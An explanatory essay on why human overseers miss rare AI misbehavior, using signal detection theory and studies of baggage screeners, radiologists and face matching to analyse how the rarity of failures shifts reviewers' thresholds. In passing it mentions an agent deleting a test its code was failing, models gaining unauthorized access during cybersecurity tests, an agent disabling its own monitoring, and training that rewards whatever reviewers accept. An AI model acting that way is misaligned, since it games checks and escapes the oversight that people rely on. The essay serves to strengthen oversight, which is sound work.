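# Base-rate bias in people who judge rare AI misbehavior

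## The claim and how it can be tested

The base rate, or prevalence, of an event is the share of cases in which it occurs. Serious misbehavior by AI systems has a low base rate. An overseer is anyone whose judgment helps train, test or supervise an AI system, including people who rate model outputs, try to make models fail or check the work of AI agents. Overseers see acceptable behavior almost every time. The claim is that long experience of acceptable behavior changes how they judge, so that they miss the rare failure or classify a new kind of failure as something familiar or harmless.

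Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, do this kind of work regularly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default setting, in which the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The developer site Hyrax reports second-hand that testers in one test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The claim predicts this decline, but it would also occur if the testers got tired or stopped reading the prompts.

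### Three ways for a failure to escape

A rare failure can be missed because no reviewer sees it, because a reviewer sees it but notices nothing wrong, or because a reviewer notices something wrong but misclassifies it.

Chance alone makes the first of these likely. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did), a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a chance of (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, of seeing no failures. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 transcripts. Reading 10,000 clean transcripts can then bias the reviewer's judgment, because her experienced base rate, the share of failures among the cases she has seen, is zero.

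Companies use automated monitors to select transcripts for people to read, rather than relying on random samples. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI filters and summarizes these further, and people read about 50 of them. Good filtering makes the base rate of misbehavior that reviewers see far higher than the true one. But if the monitors miss a whole kind of failure, reviewers may see no cases of it.

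Some failures have gone unnoticed for months because nobody had opened the transcripts, so more careful reviewers would not have helped. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained access they should not have had, and the earliest incidents dated to April. Another case, from January, was not discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

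In the second and third cases, a person has the failure in front of her. Suppose an agent deletes a test that its code was failing. One reviewer scrolls past the deletion, while another sees it but takes it for tidying up. Both approve the work, so the record looks the same in both cases.

Eye tracking has let researchers distinguish such cases in radiology. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the standard division of missed abnormalities. In some misses the radiologist's eyes never land on the abnormality, in some they rest on it for less than about half a second, and in the rest the radiologist studies it at length but still does not report it. The traditional estimate is that the three are about equally common. This is only a loose comparison to AI review, because a transcript can be very long and a reviewer may open it but never reach the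 line that matters.

The nearest evidence for AI agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent error that passed the checks in the other two. The programmers left 43 of 71 silent errors unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run only generic checks or had never tried an input that would expose the error. Others had the evidence on the screen but misread it, which is close to misfiling.

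Rarity cannot explain these misses, since two thirds of the tasks contained an error. People overlook plausible-looking mistakes even when mistakes are common, so a high miss rate at a low base rate is weak evidence of base-rate bias unless it is compared with the miss rate at a higher one. The same data contain weak evidence that recent experience matters. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent error. However, those 11 tasks came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

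### Telling poor eyesight from reluctance

A miss rate alone also doesn't show why a reviewer misses failures. She may be bad at telling failures from acceptable behavior, or she may tell them apart quite well but require a lot of evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory measures her ability to tell them apart separately from the amount of evidence she requires. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) introduces the theory for readers new to it.

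Suppose that every transcript leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, and call the strength of that impression x. The impression is noisy: the same failure can look glaring on one day and minor on the next, and some acceptable transcripts look odd. Over many transcripts, x follows one bell curve for acceptable cases and another, higher up the scale, for failures. The standard model gives both curves the same spread. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between their centers in units of that spread:

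d' = (mean for failures − mean for acceptable cases) / standard deviation

At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. To turn an impression into an answer she needs a criterion, a point on the scale above which she reports a failure. A failure above that point is a hit and a failure below it is a miss. An acceptable case above it is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. If she moves the criterion up, some false alarms become correct rejections and some hits become misses. Her d' stays as it was. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" for the share of real cases that a test or a doctor finds, as Wolfe points out. "Detection rate" is a safer name for that.)

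Both numbers follow from two rates that an experimenter can count. Let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c means a lean toward "acceptable". A reviewer who catches 84% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable cases has a d' of 2 and a c of 0. One who catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.3% also has a d' of 2, but her c is 1: she sees just as well and reports less. One who catches 50% and wrongly flags 16% has a d' of only 1. The last two miss equally often, and they need different help.

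The Claude Code figures lack the second rate because Hyrax doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in a session. If they still refused 3% at the end, the drop from 17% to 5% means their d' fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, and they had more or less stopped checking the commands. If their refusals of safe commands fell to about 0.5%, their d' held steady and only their criterion changed. The claim about base rates is mainly about this shift in criterion.

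A proper test, then, gives reviewers the same kinds of items at two base rates, with answers that the experimenter knows, and compares hits and false alarms. Ordinary work seldom allows this because missed cases often go undiscovered. Wolfe notes that a patient with a missed cancer can leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the error. A missed AI failure is just as hard to discover, so experimenters plant known cases. Psychologists have run this kind of test many times with visual search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons and found that the low-prevalence effect (the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare) comes mainly from a shift in the criterion toward "absent", with no reliable change in d'.

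### The best threshold when failures are rare

Some movement of the criterion is simply correct. Let p be the base rate of failures, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the reviewer flags a transcript, she pays for a false alarm whenever the transcript is in fact acceptable. If she passes it, she pays for a miss whenever it is a failure. Write L(x) for the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the impression x is under a failure than under acceptable behavior. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the transcript is a failure are then p/(1 − p) × L(x). Flagging is the cheaper choice when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. So she should flag when

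L(x) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

We call the right-hand side β. With two bell curves of equal spread, the best criterion is c = ln β / d'. Because of the logarithm, the base rate and the costs have separate effects on the criterion that add together.

Take a reviewer with a d' of 2.

| Base rate of failures | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Failures missed | Acceptable cases flagged | Flags that are correct |
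|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% | 5% |

When the base rate is 50% and both kinds of error count equally, β is 1 and the best criterion is at the midpoint. When the base rate is 1%, β is 99. The best criterion is then 2.3 standard deviations higher, past the center of the failure curve, and the best possible reviewer misses about 90% of failures. In a batch of 10,000 transcripts with 100 failures, she flags about 15 transcripts and is right about 10 of them. She makes about 95 errors, 90 of them missed failures, while someone who approves the whole batch without reading it makes 100. If she had left her criterion at the midpoint, she would have caught 84 failures but made nearly 1,600 errors, almost all of them false alarms.

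Anyone who scores reviewers on accuracy will therefore reward the one who misses most failures. The effect is even more extreme at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, where the best criterion misses 99.98% of failures if misses and false alarms are weighted equally.

In most safety work, it is wrong to assume that a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, so a shift toward "acceptable" can be wrong for safety even when it is entirely rational for accuracy. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the two ratios cancel, β returns to 1 and the miss rate returns to 16%, but 95 of every 100 flags are then false alarms (last column of the table). Wolfe remarks that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for more misses in screening for cancer or for threats at airports, and the same surely holds for an agent that disables its own monitoring.

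Reviewers also miss fewer failures when they are better at telling failures from normal behavior. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with a d' of 4 misses only about 20% of failures, even when misses and false alarms count equally. Tools that make failures easier to recognize improve this ability, whereas instructions to be more suspicious change how readily reviewers report a failure.

### When the shift is a bias

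A reviewer is biased when her criterion differs from the best one given the true base rate of the material she is reviewing and the harm each kind of error does. A shift in her criterion does not by itself show bias, because a good reviewer should shift it when failures are rare. But a shift that improves accuracy is still a bias if the review is meant to prevent harmful misses.

Misjudging the base rate can cause such a departure. A reviewer who has spent months on ordinary traffic, where one transcript in a thousand is a failure, may apply the same criterion to a filtered queue where one in ten is bad. People can also misjudge the consequences of their decisions, as when a rater knows that her employer checks how often she agrees with colleagues but does not know what a missed failure does later. Finally, they can misjudge how closely failures resemble acceptable cases. *Dubious decision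 evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) describes a model in which people place their criterion badly because they misjudge one or more of these three things.

The claim can be extended slightly to cover misfiling, in which a reviewer chooses the wrong explanation for what she saw. She weights each possible explanation by how common it is, then multiplies that weight by how well the explanation fits the evidence. A common, harmless explanation starts with a much higher weight, often rightly. A kind of failure she has never thought of starts with a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. A test of misfiling therefore has to ask reviewers what they think they saw, as well as whether they would flag it.

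An older finding, base-rate neglect, seems to point the other way. It is the tendency to give base rates too little weight, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it famous in the 1970s. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident, who is right about colors 80% of the time, says the taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, because green taxis are so common that false reports of blue outnumber true ones. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's reliability without any adjustment for the mix of taxis. Maya Bar-Hillel, who studied the problem in 1980, argued that people set aside a base rate when it seems less relevant to the case than the specific evidence does.

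A reviewer who ignored the base rate entirely would keep her criterion near the midpoint and raise far too many false alarms. The worry about AI oversight is the opposite, that the rarity of misbehavior makes her too ready to answer "acceptable". How she learns the base rate seems to make a large difference. In the taxi problem, people read it as a number in a text. *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (2017) notes that people often underuse base rates presented this way, though they do not neglect them entirely, and that several studies find people sensitive to base rates they have experienced directly. Overseers learn theirs case by case. Even then, rarity can make them flag more, because people without feedback sometimes widen a category as its clear examples become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

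In laboratory studies, people move their criterion in the right direction, but usually less far than the optimum requires. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, recruited 319 people online to judge which of two squares held more dots. On some trials, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points and a correct answer on the other earned one. β is 3 in both cases, so the two cues should have moved the criterion about equally far. When the cue came before the dots and favored the left side, the likelihood cue moved the median criterion to 0.58, against an optimum of 0.76. The points cue moved it to only 0.19, against an optimum of 0.69.

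The evidence that participants adjusted too little for base rates is weaker than it looks. The likelihood cue was right on 66% of trials, and the optimum for that rate would have been about 0.46. Participants adjusted less than they should have for the rate they were told, but slightly more than the true rate justified. The shortfall for payoffs doesn't have this problem, and it also appears in other data. Locke and Robinson reanalyzed a task in which one of two tones paid four times as much as the other, and found that healthy participants placed their criterion at −0.13, where the optimum was −0.4.

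Base-rate bias seems to get worse when the evidence is weak, as it is almost by definition when an AI failure is subtle. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), participants with and without autism judged faint patterns under unequal base rates, and their decision criterion moved further from the optimum as the patterns grew fainter.

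If people respond more fully to base rates than to the relative harm of misses and false alarms, oversight suffers, because rare failures call for a more lenient criterion and harmful misses call for a stricter one. For the reviewer with a d' of 2, a base rate of 1% and misses 99 times as bad as false alarms, the two shifts should cancel, leaving the best criterion at the midpoint. If she instead makes three quarters of the shift for the base rate and one quarter of the shift for harm, roughly matching the medians in the dot experiment, her criterion is about 1.15 standard deviations above the midpoint. She then misses 56% of failures, compared with 16% at the best criterion. She is far too lenient even though she under-reacts to both factors, as people in laboratories usually do. Nobody has shown that these proportions hold at 99 to 1, and the dot experiment involved no real danger.

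### How judgments become training data

An overseer's mistake can affect more than the case being judged, because developers train other models on human judgments. To build a reward model, a developer asks raters to pick the better of two outputs for the same request, then fits a model that gives each output a score r. The scores are usually fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI systems now supply part of this reward signal, but human work remains extensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the volume of one company's traffic from contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed answers.

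A safety classifier learns from individual examples labeled, for instance, "harmful" or "acceptable". It then estimates the probability that a new input, output or action is harmful. If the probability is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the system blocks the item or sends it to a person. This threshold is a criterion like a reviewer's, with the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. If a rater misses a failure, the example enters the training set as "acceptable", and if she misfiles it, it enters under the wrong category. The classifier learns from these wrong labels exactly as it does from correct ones.

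## Rare targets in baggage and mammogram screening

Airport screeners and radiologists do work much like reviewing AI transcripts. They examine one complicated image after another to find the few that show something dangerous. According to Wolfe, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

Psychologists knew by the 1960s that people who watch or listen for brief signals become less willing to report one when signals are rare. But a viewer can miss a brief signal through a momentary lapse of attention, while a bag image, mammogram or transcript stays on the screen until the viewer decides to move on. So it was not obvious that rarity would cause misses there too.

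### Looking for a tool in a cluttered picture

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed people cluttered pictures of everyday objects, somewhat like the contents of an X-rayed bag, and asked whether each picture contained a tool. People could look for as long as they liked, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when the base rate was 10%, and 30% when it was 1%. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. The researchers noticed that people answered "absent" faster and faster over a run of tool-free pictures, and suggested that people were giving up sooner than it takes, on average, to find a target.

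Giving up early is only half of the explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that a searcher uses two thresholds. She gathers evidence about one object at a time and compares it with an identification threshold, which is the criterion of signal detection theory applied to a single object. If the evidence is strong enough, she answers "present". Otherwise, she moves on to another object. The second is a quitting threshold, which she approaches as time passes. When she reaches it, she answers "absent", even if she hasn't looked at everything.

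When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before they identify an item as a target (a higher identification threshold), and they stop searching sooner (a lower quitting threshold). As a result, they may look at a gun and dismiss it, or stop before they look at it.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested this explanation against a simpler one, that people make mistakes because they rush whichever answer they give most often. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, false alarms rose, as expected if the criterion had shifted toward answering "present". The simpler explanation predicts that people would also answer "present" faster, but they did not. Wolfe and Van Wert also varied the base rate gradually between 0% and 100%. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with the base rate, while sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not.

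Eye tracking supports both parts of this explanation. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide for security staff, warns that searchers also often look at a rare target without recognizing it. How much each threshold contributes is still disputed. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in changing displays to another threshold, which sets how promising an object must look before the searcher examines it.

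### Misses that people notice too late

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff thought that habit caused many of these misses. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times may press it again and realize a moment later that there was a tool in the picture. To test this, they repeated the tool search with 20 young adults in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) and gave half of them an extra key that reversed their previous answer.

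The misses and false alarms in the table's second and third columns are averages for the ten people without the correction key. The formulas in the previous section give d' and c from those averages.

| Base rate of tools | Misses, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d' | c | Misses, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 10% |
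| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 10% |

People with the key used it almost entirely to correct misses. Before their corrections, they had missed 27% of tools at the lowest base rate, about as many as the group without the key. The group without the key also slowed down just after a miss, although nobody told them about it, so some of them probably knew they had missed a tool. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct themselves.

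That conclusion is too strong. Misses in the group with the key still rose from 4% to 10%, and the lack of a statistically significant effect among ten people is weak evidence that there was no effect.

In the first group, sensitivity (d') stays constant while the criterion (c) rises, as in a textbook criterion shift. Observers may be demanding more evidence before they report a target, or they may be pressing "absent" out of habit. Both would produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so we can't tell which is happening from the shift in c alone.

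The size of the shift is interesting too. Between base rates of 50% and 2%, the best criterion for accuracy moves by ln 49/3.7, or about 1.04, and theirs moved by 0.78, roughly three quarters of that. But they already leaned toward "absent" at 50%, so they ended up beyond the best point. They missed 31% of tools, where someone trying only to be right as often as possible would have missed about 20%. (These figures are rough, because each false-alarm rate rests on between four and seven false alarms.)

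Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They also let people correct their answers, but used a harder search through images closer to real X-rayed luggage. People still missed more targets when targets were rare. Habitual key presses can explain many misses when targets are easy to recognize and people answer quickly, but they explain much less when a person can study the target and still be unsure.

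Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their explanation applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on each bag. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands with a keystroke works more like a baggage screener, and she could well approve a deletion a moment before she realizes what it deletes. A correction key would help her only if the command can be undone.

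None of the people in these experiments had any professional training in search. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners and found that the screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. According to Caruso and colleagues, the screeners worked through long blocks of mostly harmless bags without feedback, separated by a short block with frequent targets and feedback after every bag. Their criterion became more lenient and stayed that way when targets became rare again. The short block differed from the others in both feedback and prevalence, so it is hard to tell which caused the shift.

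These screeners were new to the job, and the students in the earlier experiments shifted their criterion in a session of about 80 minutes, so the effect does not require long experience. The base rate a reviewer has seen over the past hour may be enough to raise her criterion, and a short run of failures may lower it again.

### When one kind of target is rarer than the rest

Baggage screeners search for several kinds of target, and *Relative Prevalence* points out that some turn up far more often than others. Passengers often forget a bottle of water in their bags but almost never pack a bomb, so the most dangerous kind of target is also among the rarest.

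Targets that appear once in a thousand bags are hard to study in a laboratory, because each participant would need many thousands of trials. Mitroff and Adam Biggs instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in X-rayed luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials. Of the game's 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags.

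Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that the detection rate fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency. This logarithmic relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in detection between items. They see the same danger of missing rare items in medicine. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, a possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

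The game's designers chose which items would be rare, and those items may also have been harder to recognize. Players also had little practice with them, which could have lowered their sensitivity as well as raised their criterion. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* had better control because it used two types of target and varied which was rarer. People missed the same type more often when it was the rarer of the two, so how hard an item is to recognize can't be the whole explanation.

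The same problem arises when an AI reviewer looks for many kinds of failure at once. Suppose 2% of an agent's transcripts contain a failure, and 1 failure in 40 is an attempt to disable monitoring, so 0.05% of transcripts contain such an attempt. If the reviewer finds 92% of common failures and 27% of these attempts, as the players did with their items, she finds 90% of all failures. Her employer sees only the 90% and has no reason to suspect that she misses nearly three quarters of the most serious kind. The employer needs a separate detection rate for each kind of failure, but there may be too few known cases of the rarest kinds to calculate one.

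Filtering only partly offsets the effect of rarity. If monitors catch every kind of failure equally well and fill the reviewer's queue so that half its transcripts contain a failure, attempts to disable monitoring rise to 1.25% of the queue. They are still only 1 in 40 failures, and rarity relative to other targets has its own effect. Planting test cases of one kind of failure may not help reviewers catch another, since in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* the benefit depended on how often the planted cases contained the same target.

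People may miss fewer rare targets when they know the targets are serious. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, summarize two experiments by Ryoichi Nakashima and colleagues with lung images. In the first, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, 40% of images contained a bulla (an air pocket, usually not serious), 8% a hazy nodule and 2% a cancer. Compared with novices, radiologists missed more of the minor lesions than of the serious ones. The second experiment varied the type of lesion and its prevalence separately, and radiologists found cancers more often than bullae, while novices found the two about equally often. The samples were small, but the results fit the formula for the best criterion, under which people should demand less evidence when they know a miss is harmful. This helps only with dangers the searcher already knows about, which excludes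 new kinds of AI failure.

### Cancers planted in a working clinic

All of these people knew they were in an experiment or playing a game. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists while they screened what they took to be real patients.

Robyn Birdwell, a radiologist, selected 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. In some of the cancer cases, the original screening had found the cancer and a biopsy had confirmed it. In the others, a radiologist had passed the mammogram as normal, but a screening one or two years later found the cancer, and Birdwell could see the lesion on the earlier mammogram in hindsight. The 50 healthy women had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

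The team gave each case a fictitious name and history and added the cases one at a time to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience agreed to take part. Each planted case went to only one radiologist, and each radiologist read about eight. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none reported having recognized one. The planted cancers raised the base rate from about 0.3% to about 1%.

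Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time the base rate was 50%, and they knew it was a study.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could easily be chance. All six rereaders found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one rereader. The seven were mostly hard cases, with six in the study's two hardest difficulty grades, compared with three of the other eight.

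This is the best evidence that rarity causes experienced professionals to miss targets at work, but the sample is small. Each cancer had only one reading in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate comes from 15 misses in 50 readings, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. A single reading also depends partly on luck, and six other radiologists would have found some of the missed cancers at any base rate.

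The six radiologists tested in the laboratory might simply have been better readers than their practice as a whole. Evans and colleagues checked the clinical readings by those six alone, 41% of the total, and found the same pattern, though with less statistical power. They also excluded laboratory results for cases the radiologist had already read in the clinic, so memory is unlikely to explain the pattern.

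The difference between clinic and laboratory is harder to deal with. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder with patients they believe to be real. But the consequences of a false alarm also differed. Recalling a healthy woman in the clinic means more tests for her and probably a good deal of worry, whereas a false alarm in the laboratory affects no patient. A radiologist who took that into account would flag more cases in the laboratory even if cancer were equally common in both places. The study can't separate this effect from that of prevalence.

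Something besides the criterion may also have changed. Calculated from the averages, d' was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If the criterion alone had changed, by enough to produce 30% misses, the share of healthy women recalled should have dropped to about 10%, but it was 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, this difference may be chance. Interruptions or tiredness, which are unrelated to base rates, may also have made the radiologists somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic.

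A cleaner version of the experiment would be nearly impossible with mammograms. If Evans and colleagues had raised the base rate in the clinic even to 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. To lower it to 1% in the laboratory, they would have had to ask people to read thousands of normal mammograms. AI companies could run the comparison more easily because they can change the mix of transcripts in a reviewer's queue without affecting anyone's medical care.

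### Radiologists who seemed unaffected

Ten years earlier, David Gur and colleagues tested residents, fellows and board-certified radiologists on chest images at different base rates in a laboratory, and concluded that prevalence had a marginal effect at most. Fleck and Mitroff cited this result as evidence that low prevalence does not explain misses in radiology.

But Gur's team measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, from the most lenient to the strictest. The AUC equals the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 50% for a reader who guesses and 100% for one who rates every diseased case above every healthy one.

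The curve includes every criterion, so moving from one to another leaves the area under it unchanged. A reader with a d' of 2 has an AUC of about 92% whether she misses 16% of cases or 90%. A criterion shift would therefore produce the null result, which is evidence only against a loss of sensitivity. Evans and colleagues note that Gur and colleagues reanalyzed their own data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift.

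A company that judges its reviewers by AUC could make the same mistake, because the reviewers' AUC could stay high while they marked more and more failures as acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues' study of hip fractures is harder to reconcile with the claim. They sent doctors and medical students in Taiwan two online sets of 50 hip X-rays. Fractures appeared in 80% of the images in one set and 20% in the other, and nobody told the participants these rates. Participants rated each image on a five-step scale from "no fracture, very sure" to "fracture, very sure". The experts were radiologists, orthopedists and emergency physicians, who see hip fractures at work. The novices were medical students and doctors from other fields, such as pediatricians.

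As expected, the experts' average criterion rose from −0.07 to 0.05 when fractures became the minority, and their misses rose from 20% to 24%. The novices' criterion instead fell from 0.00 to −0.11. Their misses fell from 28% to 25%, and their false alarms rose slightly. Sensitivity barely changed in either group.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices at diagnosing hip fractures relied on their beliefs about the experiment. Someone who expects a medical test to contain many fractures and finds few may start to see them in doubtful images. This is close to prevalence-induced concept change, and it would matter for AI companies that hire first-time raters, who might flag too much when failures are rare, at least at first.

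The evidence for a reversal is weak, however. The difference between the groups' shifts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither group's shift was significant alone. The two sets also shared only 15 images, 5 of them fractures, so half of the 10 fractures in the 20% set did not appear in the 80% set. This matters because the participants' criterion varied strongly with image difficulty. A 20% base rate is also far from rare, so the study can't show how novices behave when one image in a hundred shows a fracture.

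### Twenty-nine publications together

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set a low base rate (1% to 30%) against a medium one (40% to 60%), and the tasks ranged from finding a letter T among Ls to reading medical images. The team expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results from different tasks could be compared. A negative value means people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare.

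The average shift in criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where researchers often call a g of 0.8 large. The change in sensitivity was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so it could easily be zero. Results varied a good deal between studies. A new experiment should find a criterion shift between −3.50, which is enormous, and −0.10, which is barely detectable, though nearly always in the same direction. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices, and the kind of image made no clear difference.

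The true average is probably closer to zero than −1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause, and they may be right, since the studies varied so much. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data. Only a great many unpublished null results could cancel an effect this big, but it seems quite possible that −1.80 is a moderate overestimate.

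Most of the experiments used low base rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. This is a serious gap for judging AI misbehavior, which can be much rarer. Within the tested range, the shift grew roughly linearly, by about 0.05 for each percentage point between the two base rates. This trend probably breaks down below 1%. If it held, going from 5% to 0.1% would add only about 0.26 to the shift, and extreme rarity would hardly matter. But in the phone-game data, detection kept falling with each tenfold drop in frequency, and the best criterion for accuracy also keeps rising as failures get rarer. Reviewers of very rare failures may therefore miss a larger share of them than these experiments suggest.

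Feedback was the other thing that clearly changed the size of the shift. When people learned after every trial whether they had been right, the shift was larger by about 0.97, or more than half of the overall average. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "absent", so people quickly learn how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect compared with real screening, where people seldom find out quickly whether they were right. (Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on those came from one publication.)

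Fleck and Mitroff gave their participants no feedback, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of rare tools. They knew that tools were rare because an on-screen message stated the prevalence before every 200 trials. They had also been warned not to answer "absent" automatically. Radiologists likewise know that cancer is rare without hearing the outcome of each mammogram. People can learn a base rate from feedback, from instructions or from general knowledge of their job. Most people who review AI behavior don't get feedback after each case either, but a reviewer who has heard that her company's model almost never misbehaves may raise her criterion without it.

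## Fraud review of identity cards, emails and investment firms

People who commit fraud, unlike tumors, try to look ordinary, and they change their methods when reviewers learn to recognize them. An impostor borrows the passport of someone who resembles him. The sender of a phishing email copies the wording of a real bank to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file.

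In signal detection terms, a good disguise lowers the reviewer's d', which makes rare frauds even easier to miss. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with a d' of 2 who only wants to maximize her accuracy already misses about 90% of frauds. If better disguises lower her d' to 1, she misses practically all frauds. Even if she counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same drop in d' raises her miss rate from 16% to 31%. Training an AI system can also lower reviewers' d', even if the system has no intention of deceiving anyone, because training rewards whatever reviewers accept.

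### Faces that don't match the photograph

People are bad at checking photographs against faces even when they expect fakes. Scientific American's *how hard is it to catch a fake passport* describes an experiment in which supermarket shoppers paid with photo credit cards. Some of the cards showed a different person of the same gender and age. The cashiers knew about the study and had been told to watch out, but they accepted nearly half of the fraudulent cards.

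In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) tested whether people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. They showed people pairs of photographs, taken a year and a half apart on average, and asked whether both showed the same person. A mismatched pair stood for an impostor with someone else's ID. According to a summary in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021), people missed about 20% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched and about 45% when only 10% were.

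The extra misses persisted in separate experiments where Papesh and Goldinger let people correct their answers, made them rate their certainty after every decision, or offered them another look at some pairs. A second chance should have helped if people missed mismatches because they were not looking hard enough. Their response times had suggested this explanation, since they answered faster when they wrongly accepted a mismatch than when they caught one.

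In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, a key that let people correct their responses removed most of the extra misses. But it can stay unclear whether two photographs show the same person, however long a reviewer looks. She may notice that the nose is a little different and put it down to lighting or a few years' aging, an error close to misfiling.

### When nobody says that impostors are rare

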